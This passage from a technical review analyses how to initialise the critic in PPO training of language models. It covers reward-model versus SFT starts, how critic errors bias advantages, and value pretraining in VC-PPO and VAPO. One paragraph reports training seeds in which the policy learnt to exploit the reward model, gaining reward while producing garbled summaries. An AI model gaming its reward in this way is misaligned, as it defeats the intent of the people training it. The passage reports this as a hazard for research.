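Results also vary between training runs, so picking the best of six runs for each start favours whichever start happened to have a lucky run. The higher average scores are somewhat better evidence than the single highest score, although the six runs each used a different penalty and so do not repeat the same experiment.

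*Tulu 3* also found that adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable rewards gave worse results on GSM8K and noisier averages than using the verifiable rewards alone. So a reward model can provide useful initial weights for the critic even on a task where its scores are harmful as rewards. A likely reason is that the critic keeps learning. It can reuse the backbone's representation of an answer and learn from the returns how to weigh it, whereas a frozen reward model repeats its errors throughout the run.

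### The claim about better gradients and less drift

Huang and colleagues claim that a warm-started critic improves the first gradients and reduces drift, which is more than any of these experiments showed. They cite a 2023 paper by Noukhovitch and colleagues, which introduces a different remedy for drift. The method regularly resets the policy to a moving average of its earlier weights, then resets the average to the initial model. According to the abstract, these resets gave higher reward with less drift in the same number of steps. The experiments covered a small translation task, film reviews and a technical question-answering chatbot. The results in the abstract concern resetting the policy, so they do not support a claim about the critic's initial weights.

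The idea is still reasonable. If the first advantages are mostly noise, the first policy updates go in more or less random directions. They increase the KL divergence without increasing the reward, and later updates have to undo them. A critic that predicts well from the first batch would avoid this waste. But the InternLM2 critic copied from the reward model had the larger early losses, so there is no guarantee that a reward-model start predicts better in the first batches. (It had a new head, however, and the critics in Huang and colleagues' runs did not.)

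Huang and colleagues also saw severe drift in runs that started the critic from the reward model. They trained each model size with four random seeds, and two of the 1-billion-parameter runs reached a KL divergence of about 50 and 85, several times the values that Stiennon and colleagues reported for their final policies. Some of the summaries from these two runs ran words together without spaces. Both runs earned higher rewards than the others of that size, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written references less than 20% of the time. There were no matching runs from another start, so it is unclear whether a different start would have led to more or less drift.

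These runs are also a reason for caution about the other comparisons. Only the seed differed between them, yet some policies learnt to summarise and others learnt to exploit the reward model. A team that ran one seed for each of two critic starting points could easily have mistaken such a difference for an effect of the starting point. If it had judged the runs by reward alone, it would have chosen the ones that exploited the reward model.

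### Critics without a reward model, 2026

Much of the later work on critics uses verifiable rewards, where developers may have no reward model to copy. The PPO baseline in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) starts its critic from the policy's checkpoint, which did worse in *Tulu 3* than starting from a reward model. The paper's own method estimates values from the policy's internal states and scores higher overall than this baseline. The paper offers one explanation, that a full-sized critic has to learn from sparse final rewards while the policy keeps changing. If the *Tulu 3* result carries over, a general reward model would have given the baseline a better start, and the difference in scores might have been smaller.

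*S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains critics with a new head on long reasoning problems. It uses value pretraining, then updates the critic together with the policy. With a 35-billion-parameter model, this gave an average of 80.5 over seven benchmarks, compared with 76.4 for a method that replaces the critic with the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. A critic can therefore be useful without starting from a reward model, even on hard problems, but this comparison doesn't show how the same critic would have done with a reward model's weights.

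Their analysis of the new head does help to explain why different starts behave differently early on. For a linear head with weights $w$, a backbone output $h$ and a prediction error $e$, the gradients of half the squared error are

$$\nabla_w = e\,h \qquad \text{and} \qquad \nabla_h = e\,w.$$

The gradient on the head's weights $w$ is proportional to the backbone's output $h$, and the gradient passed back into the backbone is proportional to $w$. Suppose $h$ has 4,096 values of about size 1, so its length is about $\sqrt{4096} = 64$. Shen and colleagues draw the head's weights with a standard deviation of $1/(4096 + 1)$, which gives $w$ a length of about 0.016. The gradient on the head is then about 4,000 times as large as the gradient entering the backbone.

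Training programs usually clip the gradient, shrinking all of it by the same factor when its total length exceeds a threshold. With the common threshold of 1, the gradient on the head would fall from 64 to 1, and the gradient entering the backbone from 0.016 to 0.00024. The size of the head's gradient thus determines how much the backbone's gradient shrinks, which is why Shen and colleagues raise the critic's threshold to 10. Adam's rescaling can compensate for a constant factor, but the clipping factor changes from step to step.

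The clipping threshold and the new head's initial weights can affect a comparison of starting points. A critic that starts from the SFT model with a new head may learn slowly because the settings suit a trained head, even if its backbone is just as good as the reward model's. Giving both critics new heads, or training both heads briefly on a frozen backbone, would make the comparison fairer.

### How the 2023 and 2024 results can both be right

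"No lasting difference" and "consistently better" sound contradictory, but Zheng and colleagues were describing how training as a whole converged, while the developers of InternLM2 were also looking at the critic's loss. A critic can be consistently better by that measure with hardly any effect on the policy. At $\lambda = 1$ the expected squared error at a given state is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(G_t - V(s_t))^2\big] = \operatorname{Var}(G_t \mid s_t) + \big(V^{\pi}(s_t) - V(s_t)\big)^2 .$$

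The first term comes from the randomness of the policy's continuation, which no critic can predict. The second is the critic's own error. In a fictitious example with two critics, A and B, the first term is 1.00 for both, and the second is 0.05 for A and 0.10 for B, so their expected losses are 1.05 and 1.10. With large batches, A's loss will be lower almost every time. But since the advantage at $\lambda = 1$ is $G_t - V(s_t)$, these losses also measure how much the advantages vary, and a difference of 5% will barely change how fast the policy learns.

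The critic has more influence when $\lambda$ is below 1. The InternLM2 runs used $\lambda = 0.99$, at which the weight on later temporal-difference errors halves about every 69 tokens. In answers of several hundred tokens, improving the critic's predictions can therefore visibly improve the policy. The higher rewards that the developers report are consistent with this, but they did not isolate the effect of $\lambda$ on results from the two starting points.

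The most important difference is probably in the reward models. InternLM2's had been through supervised fine-tuning and was trained on up to 2.4 million comparisons. The one that Zheng and colleagues used had been trained for less time than their SFT model, and on far fewer comparisons than InternLM2's. It would not be surprising if copying the first gave a clear advantage and copying the second gave none. The benefit in practice would then depend on how much a particular reward model has learnt that the SFT model has not.

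Chance could also explain the InternLM2 result. "Consistently" there refers to successive iterations, which are not independent observations. A policy that is ahead at iteration 100 starts iteration 101 from better weights and will probably still be ahead. Two runs with the same kind of start but different seeds could therefore separate early and stay apart. Repeating the comparison with several seeds and with reward models trained on different amounts of data would show which explanation is right.

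### Stability and sample efficiency

The evidence shows no clear stability advantage for the reward-model start over the SFT start. Zheng and colleagues compared fluctuations directly and found no significant difference, and the larger early losses in the InternLM2 test slightly favour the SFT start. *Tulu 3* compares scores, which do not measure stability. The developers of InternLM2 describe their training as remarkably stable, but they attribute this partly to repeated updates of the reward model between rounds of PPO.

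Value pretraining has better support as a way to stabilise training. Zheng and colleagues observed this benefit in dialogue, and Kumar and colleagues found large gains from it with an untrained head. It may matter even more for long chains of reasoning, where VC-PPO uses it to counter a bias from the critic's initialisation, according to *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026). The three direct comparisons provide little evidence about such cases because they used mostly dialogue and school mathematics, whereas some of the answers that Shen and colleagues analyse are longer than 20,000 tokens.

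The evidence for better sample efficiency, meaning a better policy from the same number of sampled answers, is stronger but still modest. Starting the critic from the reward model earned higher rewards at the same iteration in the InternLM2 test. In *Tulu 3*, it reached higher test scores in runs of about 100,000 answers. Zheng and colleagues saw no such advantage by the end of their runs. Because two of the three results favour the reward model and none shows lasting harm from it, it is a sensible default when a well-trained reward model is already available, although these results don't justify expecting a large saving in samples.

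None of the three comparisons reports how many answers each starting point needs to reach a given level of performance, which would be the most useful number. The gap between two reward curves is a poor substitute. If one run is 0.1 points ahead while both are gaining 0.01 points per iteration, it is about 10 iterations ahead. If both are gaining only 0.001 points per iteration, the same gap corresponds to 100 iterations. Late in training, when the curves flatten, a small and perhaps accidental difference in reward can therefore look like a large reduction in the number of iterations needed.

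The compute needed to obtain the starting weights also matters. In ordinary RLHF the reward model already exists, so copying it requires no extra training. Value pretraining requires generating extra answers. If the 50 critic-only iterations in the InternLM2 recipe are as large as the others, they add 12.5% to a run of 400. With verifiable rewards, the reward model may also require extra training, because the reward doesn't depend on it. The final 8-billion-parameter reward model in *Tulu 3* took 9 hours to train on eight GPUs, and the final reinforcement-learning run took 65 hours on the same number. A team that trained such a model only to initialise the critic would have to shorten the run by about 14% to keep the total time the same.

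## Why scores on unfinished text are not values

Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Italy, and the answer so far is "The capital of Italy is". A reward model would be right to score this low as a finished answer, but it has a high value as a state in PPO, because any competent policy will write "Rome" next and earn a good score. A critic that starts as a full copy of the reward model, including its head, initially predicts whatever the reward model outputs for such fragments. Those outputs can be far from the values, and they may not even be sensible ratings of the fragments.

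### What the loss leaves undetermined

The reward model's loss uses only the score at the end of the text. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a model that minimises this loss may therefore assign any score to a partial answer. In their extreme example, a model outputs 0 after every token except the last, where it gives the correct score. This model minimises the training loss, but as a critic it would predict 0 for every unfinished answer.

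The theorem concerns what the loss permits, but a real network computes all its outputs with the same weights, so training on the last output might still make the earlier ones useful. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, measured this effect in ordinary reward models built on seven base models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. On complete answers, these models gave the preferred answer the higher score in 83.9% to 93.5% of pairs. On the first halves of the same answers, the figure was 48.0% to 60.1%, where guessing would give 50%. The two largest models did best, though they also trained with different batch sizes.

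The first half of an answer reveals more about which answer is better than such low accuracy suggests. Nikulkov added a loss term that pulls each intermediate score towards the final one. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, giving this term a weight of 0.01 raised accuracy on first halves from 53.4% to 77.9%, while accuracy on complete answers barely changed (92.6% and 92.7%). Two reward models can therefore be about equally accurate on complete answers but differ by more than 24 percentage points on first halves.

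Accuracy on pairs measures only whether two scores are in the right order, but a critic's scores must also be at the right level. In the main experiment, the ordinary Llama reward model had a mean squared difference of 13.62 between its intermediate and final scores, or a typical distance of 3.7 points. Some of that distance is unavoidable, since even a perfect critic cannot know halfway through how an answer will turn out. But using the first added term with a second, which pulls neighbouring scores together, reduced the mean squared difference to 1.22. Part of the reduction may come from a narrower range of scores, but most of the original distance was probably error.

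Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, explain why the errors tend to be underestimates. Reward models tend to score incomplete text lower, and the text is less complete at earlier tokens. Incompleteness doesn't lower a value in this way, because a value already includes the policy's expected completion.

### Partial scores in guided generation

Researchers have also tested partial scores outside PPO. In reward-guided text generation, the language model stays frozen and a reward model influences each token as the answer is written. For a candidate token $v$ after the text $y_{<i}$, the program computes

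$$\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{<i}) + \beta\, r_\phi(x,y_{<i}v),$$

and then chooses the token with the highest total or samples in proportion to its exponential. (Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the reward model's influence, not of a KL penalty.) The method works well only if the score of an unfinished text indicates how good the finished text will be, which is also what PPO needs from a critic.

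ARGS, an early method of this kind, uses an ordinary reward model trained on full answers. Rashid and colleagues instead train on pairs of partial answers, treating the beginning of a preferred answer as preferred. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the difference between two partial scores gives the probability that the first text continues into the preferred answer. This probability is close to a value, but it depends on how answers continue in the preference data rather than under the current policy.

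On Reddit summaries, the new reward model led to an average reward of 2.06, compared with 1.57 for ARGS, when both methods always chose the highest-scoring token. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.2, so the evidence for a difference is moderate. In English-to-German translation, ARGS lowered the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 31.7 to 29.4. The new reward model raised it to 33.2, but each figure has an uncertainty of about 3.5, which is larger than either change. A follow-up, *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025), again concludes that existing reward models lead to sub-optimal continuations.

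Several other projects train on partial text. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) uses a loss that encourages the model to predict the correct reward after every token, and *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) trains for consistency between the scores of partial and complete text.

The partial scores of ordinary reward models can still be useful, however. On the same Reddit task, ARGS earned an average reward of 1.57, while sampling without guidance earned −0.11. The scores evidently contained a good deal of information about which token to choose, even though the loss did not guarantee this.

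*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger claim that an ordinary reward model approximates the base model's value function if its scores are read only at the ends of complete units of meaning. The method finds these points from the language model's uncertainty about the next token, which tends to jump where a new unit begins. Partial scores correlated much better with final scores at these points than at fixed intervals. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports high correlations even for blocks of fixed length. Over 50 prompts, the correlation with the final score rose from 0.51 after the first block to 0.97 after the third.

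These correlations are good evidence about ranking and almost none about level. If every partial score were exactly 5 points below the final score, the correlation would be perfect and every prediction would be wrong by 5. A value function has to meet a stricter condition. When the only reward comes at the end, the law of total expectation gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi}(s_t)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \quad \text{for every } t,$$

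where the average runs over the same set of answers at each position. (For an answer that has already ended, its final score takes the place of the prediction.) Plotted against position, the average prediction should therefore be a flat line at the average reward.

Li and colleagues find that the average score rises with the length of the partial text, so their method raises its acceptance threshold with length. Some of the rise may come from selection, because only long answers have long beginnings, and long answers also scored higher. Still, the changing threshold means that the method in effect compares texts of similar length. PPO makes no such adjustment. It subtracts the prediction before a token from the prediction after it, so any rise with position enters the temporal-difference errors.

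The correlation of 0.97 is also weak evidence because it comes from a DeBERTa reward model, which processes text in both directions and returns one score for the whole input. It therefore scores a fragment as if it were a complete text. A copied critic instead uses the head's output after an ordinary token in the middle of an answer, where the reward model's loss does not apply.

### The scores of one summary

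Huang and colleagues report the scores that a 1-billion-parameter reward model assigned after individual tokens of a summary. The first six scores ranged from −7.04 to −4.47. The summary ended with "leave me alone?", and the score rose from −4.63 after "leave" to −3.93 after "me", −1.83 after "alone", 0.24 after the question mark and 0.65 at the end-of-text token. Only the last score is the summary's reward. Scores before the end-of-text token were almost always negative for all the policies and reward models they examined. Their critic starts PPO with the same pattern because they copy the reward model's head along with its backbone.

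The advantage for "me" is measured against the prediction made before it, which is the score after "leave", −4.63. With no KL penalty, as in the first batch, these scores would produce the following advantages for the last four tokens.

| | "me" | "alone" | "?" | End of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the token | −4.63 | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 |
| Next prediction, or final reward | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
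| Temporal-difference error | 0.70 | 2.10 | 2.07 | 0.41 |
| Advantage at $\lambda = 0.95$ | 4.91 | 4.44 | 2.46 | 0.41 |
| Advantage minus the mean of the four | 1.86 | 1.38 | −0.60 | −2.65 |

A critic that predicted 0.65 throughout would have given all four tokens an advantage of zero, because the summary scored exactly as expected. Instead, "me" gets an advantage of 4.91. With these reward models, the final scores of validation summaries have a standard deviation of about 1.7, so the error is much larger than most real differences in quality.

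PPO subtracts the mean from the advantages before it updates the policy. This removes the part of the error that all tokens share, but the error is several points larger for "me" than for the end-of-text token. That difference remains, so the advantages do not return to zero.

PPO takes the mean over a whole batch rather than over four tokens, but the problem remains. Suppose every summary in the batch has 53 tokens and ends with these scores, and that the prediction before each earlier token is also −4.63. The advantages then shrink by 5% per token going back from "me", to 0.40 at the first token, and their mean is 1.85. After centring, "me" is about 3.1 too high, while the first token and the end-of-text token are each about 1.45 too low.

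### How the critic's errors reach the advantages

The same calculation works for any error. Let the critic predict $V(s) = V^{\pi}(s) + e(s)$, where $e(s)$ is its error in state $s$. Each temporal-difference error then changes by $e(s_{t+1}) - e(s_t)$. The last one changes by $-e(s_T)$ alone, because the value after the end-of-text token is zero by definition. GAE multiplies these changes by $1, \lambda, \lambda^2$ and so on and adds them up. Each later error $e(s_{t+l})$ appears twice in the sum, once with weight $\lambda^{l-1}$ and once with weight $-\lambda^{l}$. Collecting terms gives

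$$\Delta \hat A_t = -e(s_t) + (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{l-1} e(s_{t+l}).$$

For the token "me" in the example, the errors relative to 0.65 are −5.28 before it and −4.58, −2.48 and −0.41 in the three states after it. The formula gives $5.28 - 0.05\,(4.58 + 0.95 \times 2.48 + 0.9025 \times 0.41) = 4.91$, as in the table. If the error is a constant $c$, the formula reduces to $-c\lambda^{T-t}$, the expression given earlier for a reward model with the wrong offset.

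The term $-e(s_t)$ depends only on the text before the token, so it adds the same amount to the advantage of every token the policy might choose next. Averaged over those choices, its effect on the gradient is

$$-e(s_t)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s_t) = -e(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s_t) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Schulman and colleagues use this fact in their paper on GAE to show that the prediction at $s_t$ does not bias the gradient.

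The errors inside the sum are for states after the chosen token. They can differ depending on which token is chosen, so they do not generally cancel. The factor $1-\lambda$ removes them regardless of the critic's predictions only when $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 0.95$ the factor is small, but the sum has many terms. For the first token of a 53-token summary, the weights on the later errors add up to $1 - 0.95^{52}$, or about 0.93.

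Centring the advantages cannot remove this bias. Subtracting the batch mean lowers every advantage by the same amount, which hardly changes the expected gradient, for the same reason that $-e(s_t)$ does not. It only reduces noise. (The cancellation is exact for the first update on a batch. In later updates on the same batch, PPO's clipping and the reuse of the same samples make it approximate.)

Yuan and colleagues state that using an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient, even for $\lambda$ below 1. Their derivation correctly drops the prediction at $s_t$ but keeps the later predictions as part of the estimated returns. The statement is therefore true only if those predictions are accurate or $\lambda$ is 1.

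### Where bias comes from

If the error depended only on the position in the answer, and every continuation had the same length, the sum in the formula would be the same for every possible next token and would drop out of the expected gradient. A tendency to score early text low therefore does not by itself make the policy prefer one word to another, but it can affect when the policy stops.

Return to the summary at the point after "leave me alone?", where the copied critic predicts 0.24. The policy can end there and earn 0.65. Alternatively it can write another sentence, so that it passes through 20 more unfinished states, each with a predicted value of −5, and then end with the same score of 0.65. Without a KL penalty the two choices are equally good. At $\lambda = 1$ both get an advantage of 0.41. At $\lambda = 0.95$ ending still gets 0.41, but the first token of the new sentence gets

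$$-0.24 - 5\,(1 - 0.95^{20}) + 0.95^{20}\times 0.65 \approx -3.21.$$

Ending now looks 3.6 points better than continuing only because it avoids the states with low predictions. The policy will learn to stop early even if doing so does not increase the reward. This is consistent with the sudden shortening of answers that Yuan and colleagues observed in long mathematical reasoning. If the predictions are too high instead, training favours continuing.

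Errors that depend on content, such as a higher score for a particular style, can bias the choice between words as well.

### Noise

The term $-e(s_t)$ has no effect on the average gradient, but PPO estimates the gradient from a finite batch of samples, where the term adds noise. The printed scores for the summary's ten unfinished states give a rough estimate of how much. If the correct value in each state were 0.65, the errors would have a mean of −5.0 and a variance of 4.3. At $\lambda = 1$, where noise is the only effect, they would add $5.0^2 + 4.3$, or about 29, to the mean squared advantage. For comparison, the variance of the final scores is about 2.7 (calculated from the standard deviation before rounding to 1.7).

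Centring helps a great deal here because it removes the squared mean. That leaves 4.3, so the mean squared advantage is about 7.0 instead of 2.7. The variance of a gradient estimate is roughly proportional to the mean squared advantage, so PPO would need around 2.6 times as many summaries for an equally precise gradient. Because PPO also divides the advantages by their standard deviation, the noise reduces the effect of real differences between summaries by a factor of $\sqrt{2.6} \approx 1.6$, rather than making the updates larger.

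The estimate is crude. The printed scores come from the two ends of the summary, where they may vary more than in the middle. But the 2.7 includes differences between prompts, which an accurate critic would predict, so the noise in a real run could be relatively larger.

For a critic with errors of this size, $\lambda = 1$ is safer because the errors then slow the policy's learning but do not push it in a consistently wrong direction. A lower $\lambda$ is usually recommended because it reduces variance, but it replaces part of the observed reward with the critic's later predictions, which usually aren't good enough for this at the start of a run with a copied critic.

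### How long the error lasts

Huang and colleagues do not report how quickly their critic corrected its predictions, but their settings allow an estimate. Value clipping allows a prediction to change by about 0.2 per batch of 512 summaries. At that rate, correcting an error of 5 points takes 25 batches, or 1.3% of the run's roughly 1,950.

This assumes that each batch moves every prediction by the full 0.2, that what the critic learns on one set of prompts carries over to the next, and that the values stay roughly constant while the policy changes. None of these is certain. Updates for other tokens can move a prediction beyond the clipping limit, because all predictions depend on the same weights. A low learning rate could keep predictions from reaching the limit.

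The estimate further assumes that the targets are right, and at $\lambda$ below 1 they are not. Because the target is the advantage plus the critic's old prediction, the term $-e(s_t)$ in the formula above cancels, which leaves a target error of

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{l-1} e(s_{t+l}).$$

At $\lambda = 0.95$, the targets for early tokens consist mostly of the critic's own later predictions, so predictions near the end have to improve before those near the beginning can. The weights in the sum extend $1/(1-\lambda) = 20$ tokens ahead on average, so corrections move back by about 20 tokens per batch at best. This adds only two or three batches for a summary, but corrections would take about 100 batches to reach the beginning of a 2,000-token answer. Targets computed with $\lambda = 1$ avoid this delay.

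In Nikulkov's PPO runs with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a critic initialised from an ordinary reward model took 20 to 30 steps to become accurate, close to the estimate of 25 batches. These runs used $\lambda = 1$, so the targets contained no predictions, and the critic learned from the start alongside the policy. The agreement is partly luck, because the batches were twice as large, the prompts were general instructions, and the critic's learning rate was higher. But it supports the order of magnitude. The InternLM2 critic's early deficit also lasted about 20 iterations, although that critic had a new head and so did not start with the reward model's scores.

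The critic's predictions take about 25 batches to reach the right level. These are only 1.3% of the batches in the run, but they come when the learning rate is highest, because Huang and colleagues lower it linearly during training. If it falls to zero by the end, these batches account for about 2.5% of the total learning rate. Huang and colleagues also make four updates per batch, so the policy is updated about 100 times in this period. In a shorter run, with 100,000 answers and the same batch size, 25 batches would be 13% of the total.

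## Calibrating the critic before the policy moves

By the estimates above, a critic copied from a reward model takes roughly 25 batches to reach the right level, and in an ordinary PPO run the policy learns from its predictions during that time. The obvious remedy is to train the critic before the policy starts learning. Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance's Seed research group tested this on long mathematical reasoning, where PPO with the usual settings failed outright, and called their method value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO).

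### How PPO failed on long answers

The policy was Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned it on a few dozen examples of writing out the reasoning before the answer. They then ran PPO on past problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, and on some artificial problems of similar difficulty. A program gave +1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. They used no KL penalty, set $\lambda$ to 0.95, and initialised the critic from a reward model.

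As soon as training began, the answers became much shorter and the AIME scores fell. The program did not score the reasoning and should not have favoured short answers, so Yuan and colleagues looked for the cause in the advantages. They plotted the critic's predictions and the advantages against token position and found that, at the start of an answer, the predictions were lowest and the advantages highest. They attribute this to the reward model, which tends to give lower scores to less complete text. The critic copied from it therefore predicts higher values as the answer grows. Each rise adds a positive temporal-difference error, and early tokens accumulate the most of these errors. They argue that the policy then favours early tokens and so writes shorter answers.

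### Why the skew does not explain the shortening

The last step of this argument doesn't follow, because PPO compares the possible next tokens at one position with each other, not early tokens with late ones. Answers get shorter if the critic's errors make ending look better than continuing, as in the earlier summary example.

In a fictitious example, the policy is partway through a problem. It can guess, which takes it through 10 more unfinished states and is right 5% of the time, or it can reason through 2,000 more and be right 40% of the time. With rewards of +1 and −1, guessing is worth −0.9 and reasoning −0.2. At $\lambda = 0.95$, however, a critic that predicts −3 for every unfinished state gives guessing an estimated return of

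$$-3\,(1-0.95^{10}) + 0.95^{10}\times(-0.9) \approx -1.74.$$

Reasoning gets almost exactly −3, because the final reward is too far away to count.

| Critic's prediction in unfinished states | Estimated return from guessing | Estimated return from reasoning | Tokens with the highest advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | −0.90 | −0.20 | None in particular |
| Always −3 | −1.74 | −3.00 | Late |
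| Always +3 | 0.66 | 3.00 | Early |

Whether answers shrink depends on whether the critic's predictions lie below the returns, which a plot of advantages against token position does not show. A critic that always predicts −3 would train the policy to guess, even though it inflates the advantages of late tokens. One that always predicts +3 would train the policy to write more, and it produces a skew towards early tokens like the one in the plots.

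Yuan and colleagues' broader diagnosis still holds up well. A reward model that scores incomplete text low would make continuing a response look bad. Length no longer collapsed after value pretraining, which is good evidence that the critic caused the collapse. But the skew disappeared at the same time, so the experiment cannot show that the skew was the mechanism.

The example also shows the gap in the derivation used to justify a lower $\lambda$ for the policy. It leaves the critic's later predictions in the estimated returns, and here those predictions reversed the ranking of guessing and reasoning. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) likewise describes only $\lambda = 1$ as free of this bias.

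A lower $\lambda$ for the policy is still defensible once the critic is accurate, because the bias is a weighted sum of the critic's errors and is then small. How safe the lower $\lambda$ is therefore depends on how well the critic has been trained before and during PPO.

### Value pretraining and two values of λ

Value pretraining as Yuan and colleagues describe it has three steps:

1. Freeze the policy, usually the SFT model, and let it keep writing answers. Train the critic on the observed returns, which means $\lambda = 1$. With no KL penalty, the target at every token is simply the answer's final reward, +1 or −1.
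2. Continue until the value loss and the explained variance indicate that the critic has converged.
3. Save the critic and load it at the start of the PPO run. The same checkpoint can serve every later run that starts from the same policy.

The paper's second step requires both the loss and the explained variance to reach "sufficiently low values". This must be a slip, since the explained variance should rise as the loss falls.

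Once PPO starts, the program computes GAE twice for each batch, with one $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages and another for the critic's targets. Yuan and colleagues keep the critic's $\lambda$ at 1 so that the targets contain none of the critic's own predictions, while the policy can use a lower $\lambda$ to reduce noise. The second calculation takes little extra compute because it reuses the same rewards and predictions.

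During pretraining, the value loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the fast stage as the critic finding the right range and the slow stage as the critic learning which tokens make success more likely. If that is right, correcting the offset and scale of the copied head by hand would save part of the fast stage but could not replace the slow one.

### What the VC-PPO numbers measure

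Yuan and colleagues limited the context to about 8,000 tokens for their ablations. They compared VC-PPO with ordinary PPO and with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic and compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

| Method | Value pretraining | λ for the policy | λ for the critic | AIME problems solved per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
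| PPO | No | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| VC-PPO without separate λ | Yes | 1 (inferred) | 1 (inferred) | 29.4% |
| VC-PPO | Yes | 0.99 (inferred) | 1 | 41.9% |
| GRPO | – | – | – | 35.8% |

The inferred values come from a second experiment in the same paper, which kept the critic's $\lambda$ at 1 and varied the policy's. It gave 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. The run "without separate λ" matches the run with policy $\lambda = 1$ on AIME, both per attempt and within 32 attempts, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The two differ only on Codeforces programming problems, with scores of 9.9 and 8.4. So the run "without separate λ" almost certainly used $\lambda = 1$ for both networks rather than 0.95.

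Two things changed between the 5.6% and 29.4% results: the critic was pretrained, and $\lambda$ rose from 0.95 to 1. Raising $\lambda$ alone could have prevented the collapse, because at $\lambda = 1$ the critic's errors cannot make guessing look better than reasoning on average. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), a separate project that trained base models with PPO, offers some support. Its reward rose quickly and stayed stable at $\lambda = 1$, but at 0.95 the reward rose slowly and fluctuated, and answer length was unstable. A run with $\lambda = 1$ and no value pretraining would have separated the two effects in VC-PPO.

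The step from 29.4% to 41.9% is easier to interpret because both runs had value pretraining and critic targets with $\lambda = 1$, so the gain came from the policy's lower $\lambda$. With a reasonably accurate critic, the benefit of less noise apparently outweighed the bias. With the policy's $\lambda$ at 0.9, most of the gain disappeared.

The paper's introduction reports an improvement from 5.6 to 49.0, but the higher score comes from runs with a context of 16,000 tokens, for which the results table lists 48.8. GRPO scored 38.9 in that setting. Comparing runs with the same context length, the improvement over PPO is from 5.6 to 41.9 at the shorter length, and the gain over GRPO is about 10 points at the longer one.

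Yuan and colleagues also varied the amount of value pretraining and compared the policies after 100 steps of PPO. With 50, 100 and 150 steps of pretraining, the AIME scores were 20.6%, 30.1% and 25.1%. They suggest that the critic overfits after 100 steps of pretraining. The other measures show little sign of this. Between 100 and 150 steps, the share of AIME problems solved within 32 attempts went from 63.3% to 63.6%, and the GPQA score from 48.5% to 48.4%. A year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the 5-point drop equals one and a half problems. The evidence that 50 steps were too few is stronger, because all four measures improved between 50 and 100 steps.

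### VAPO: removing pretraining alone

A month later, the same group published the missing comparison in *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). They again trained Qwen2.5-32B with a critic that started from a reward model. They made seven changes to PPO, including 50 steps of value pretraining and separate $\lambda$ values, and then removed each change in turn.

| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
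| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| All seven changes | 60 |
| Without value pretraining | 11 |
| Without separate λ | 33 |
| Without a λ that depends on length | 45 |

Without value pretraining, answers collapsed as they had in ordinary PPO, where the policy ended up answering directly with no reasoning. Removing any of the four changes not in the table lowered the score by 5 to 14 points. The complete method scored 60 or 61 in each of three runs. The versions with a change removed seem to have had one run each, but the 49-point loss from removing value pretraining is far larger than the variation between the complete method's runs.

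Another feature of VAPO explains why so much depended on the pretraining. Its $\lambda$ for the policy varies with the length $\ell$ of the answer:

$$\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha\,\ell}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05.$$

For an answer of 2,000 tokens this gives 0.99, and for one of 10,000 tokens 0.998. The advantage then has an average horizon of $\alpha\ell$ tokens, or 5% of the answer. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) points out that the final reward's weight in the first token's advantage is about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ whatever the length. At $\alpha = 0.05$ that is $e^{-20}$, or about two billionths. The formula treats long and short answers alike, but in both, the early tokens' advantages depend almost entirely on the critic's predictions, with nothing to correct those predictions if they are wrong.

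Later projects chose a larger $\alpha$. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* compared $\lambda$ fixed at 0.99, $\lambda$ fixed at 1 and the length-dependent formula with $\alpha = 0.4$, which gives the final reward a weight of 8%. Training with 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but performance on validation problems then declined markedly. Training with 1 was slower but avoided the decline, and the length-dependent $\lambda$ gave the best compromise. *Limite 1B* (2026) sets the weight directly to one half, using $\lambda = 0.5^{1/\ell}$. Both keep the critic's $\lambda$ at 1.

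It is uncertain how much data the 50 steps in *VAPO* represent. They come to about 410,000 answers if a step is a full batch of 8,192, but only about 26,000 if it is one minibatch of 512. Anyone who copies a number of pretraining steps from a paper, including InternLM2's 50 critic-only iterations, first has to check how many answers each step covers.

Neither ByteDance study tried initialising the critic from the SFT model and then pretraining it the same way. Their results show that starting from the reward model is risky on long answers when PPO begins with a low $\lambda$ and without pretraining the critic, but they leave open whether the reward model's weights still help or hurt after pretraining.

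### Value pretraining in 2026

The more recent projects mostly have no reward model to copy, but they still pretrain their critics. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks in a Linux terminal. The critic is a second copy of the language model with a new head. In a first run, which rewarded only complete solutions, the critic's explained variance began at −33.6 and was below 0 at 30 of the 58 logged steps.

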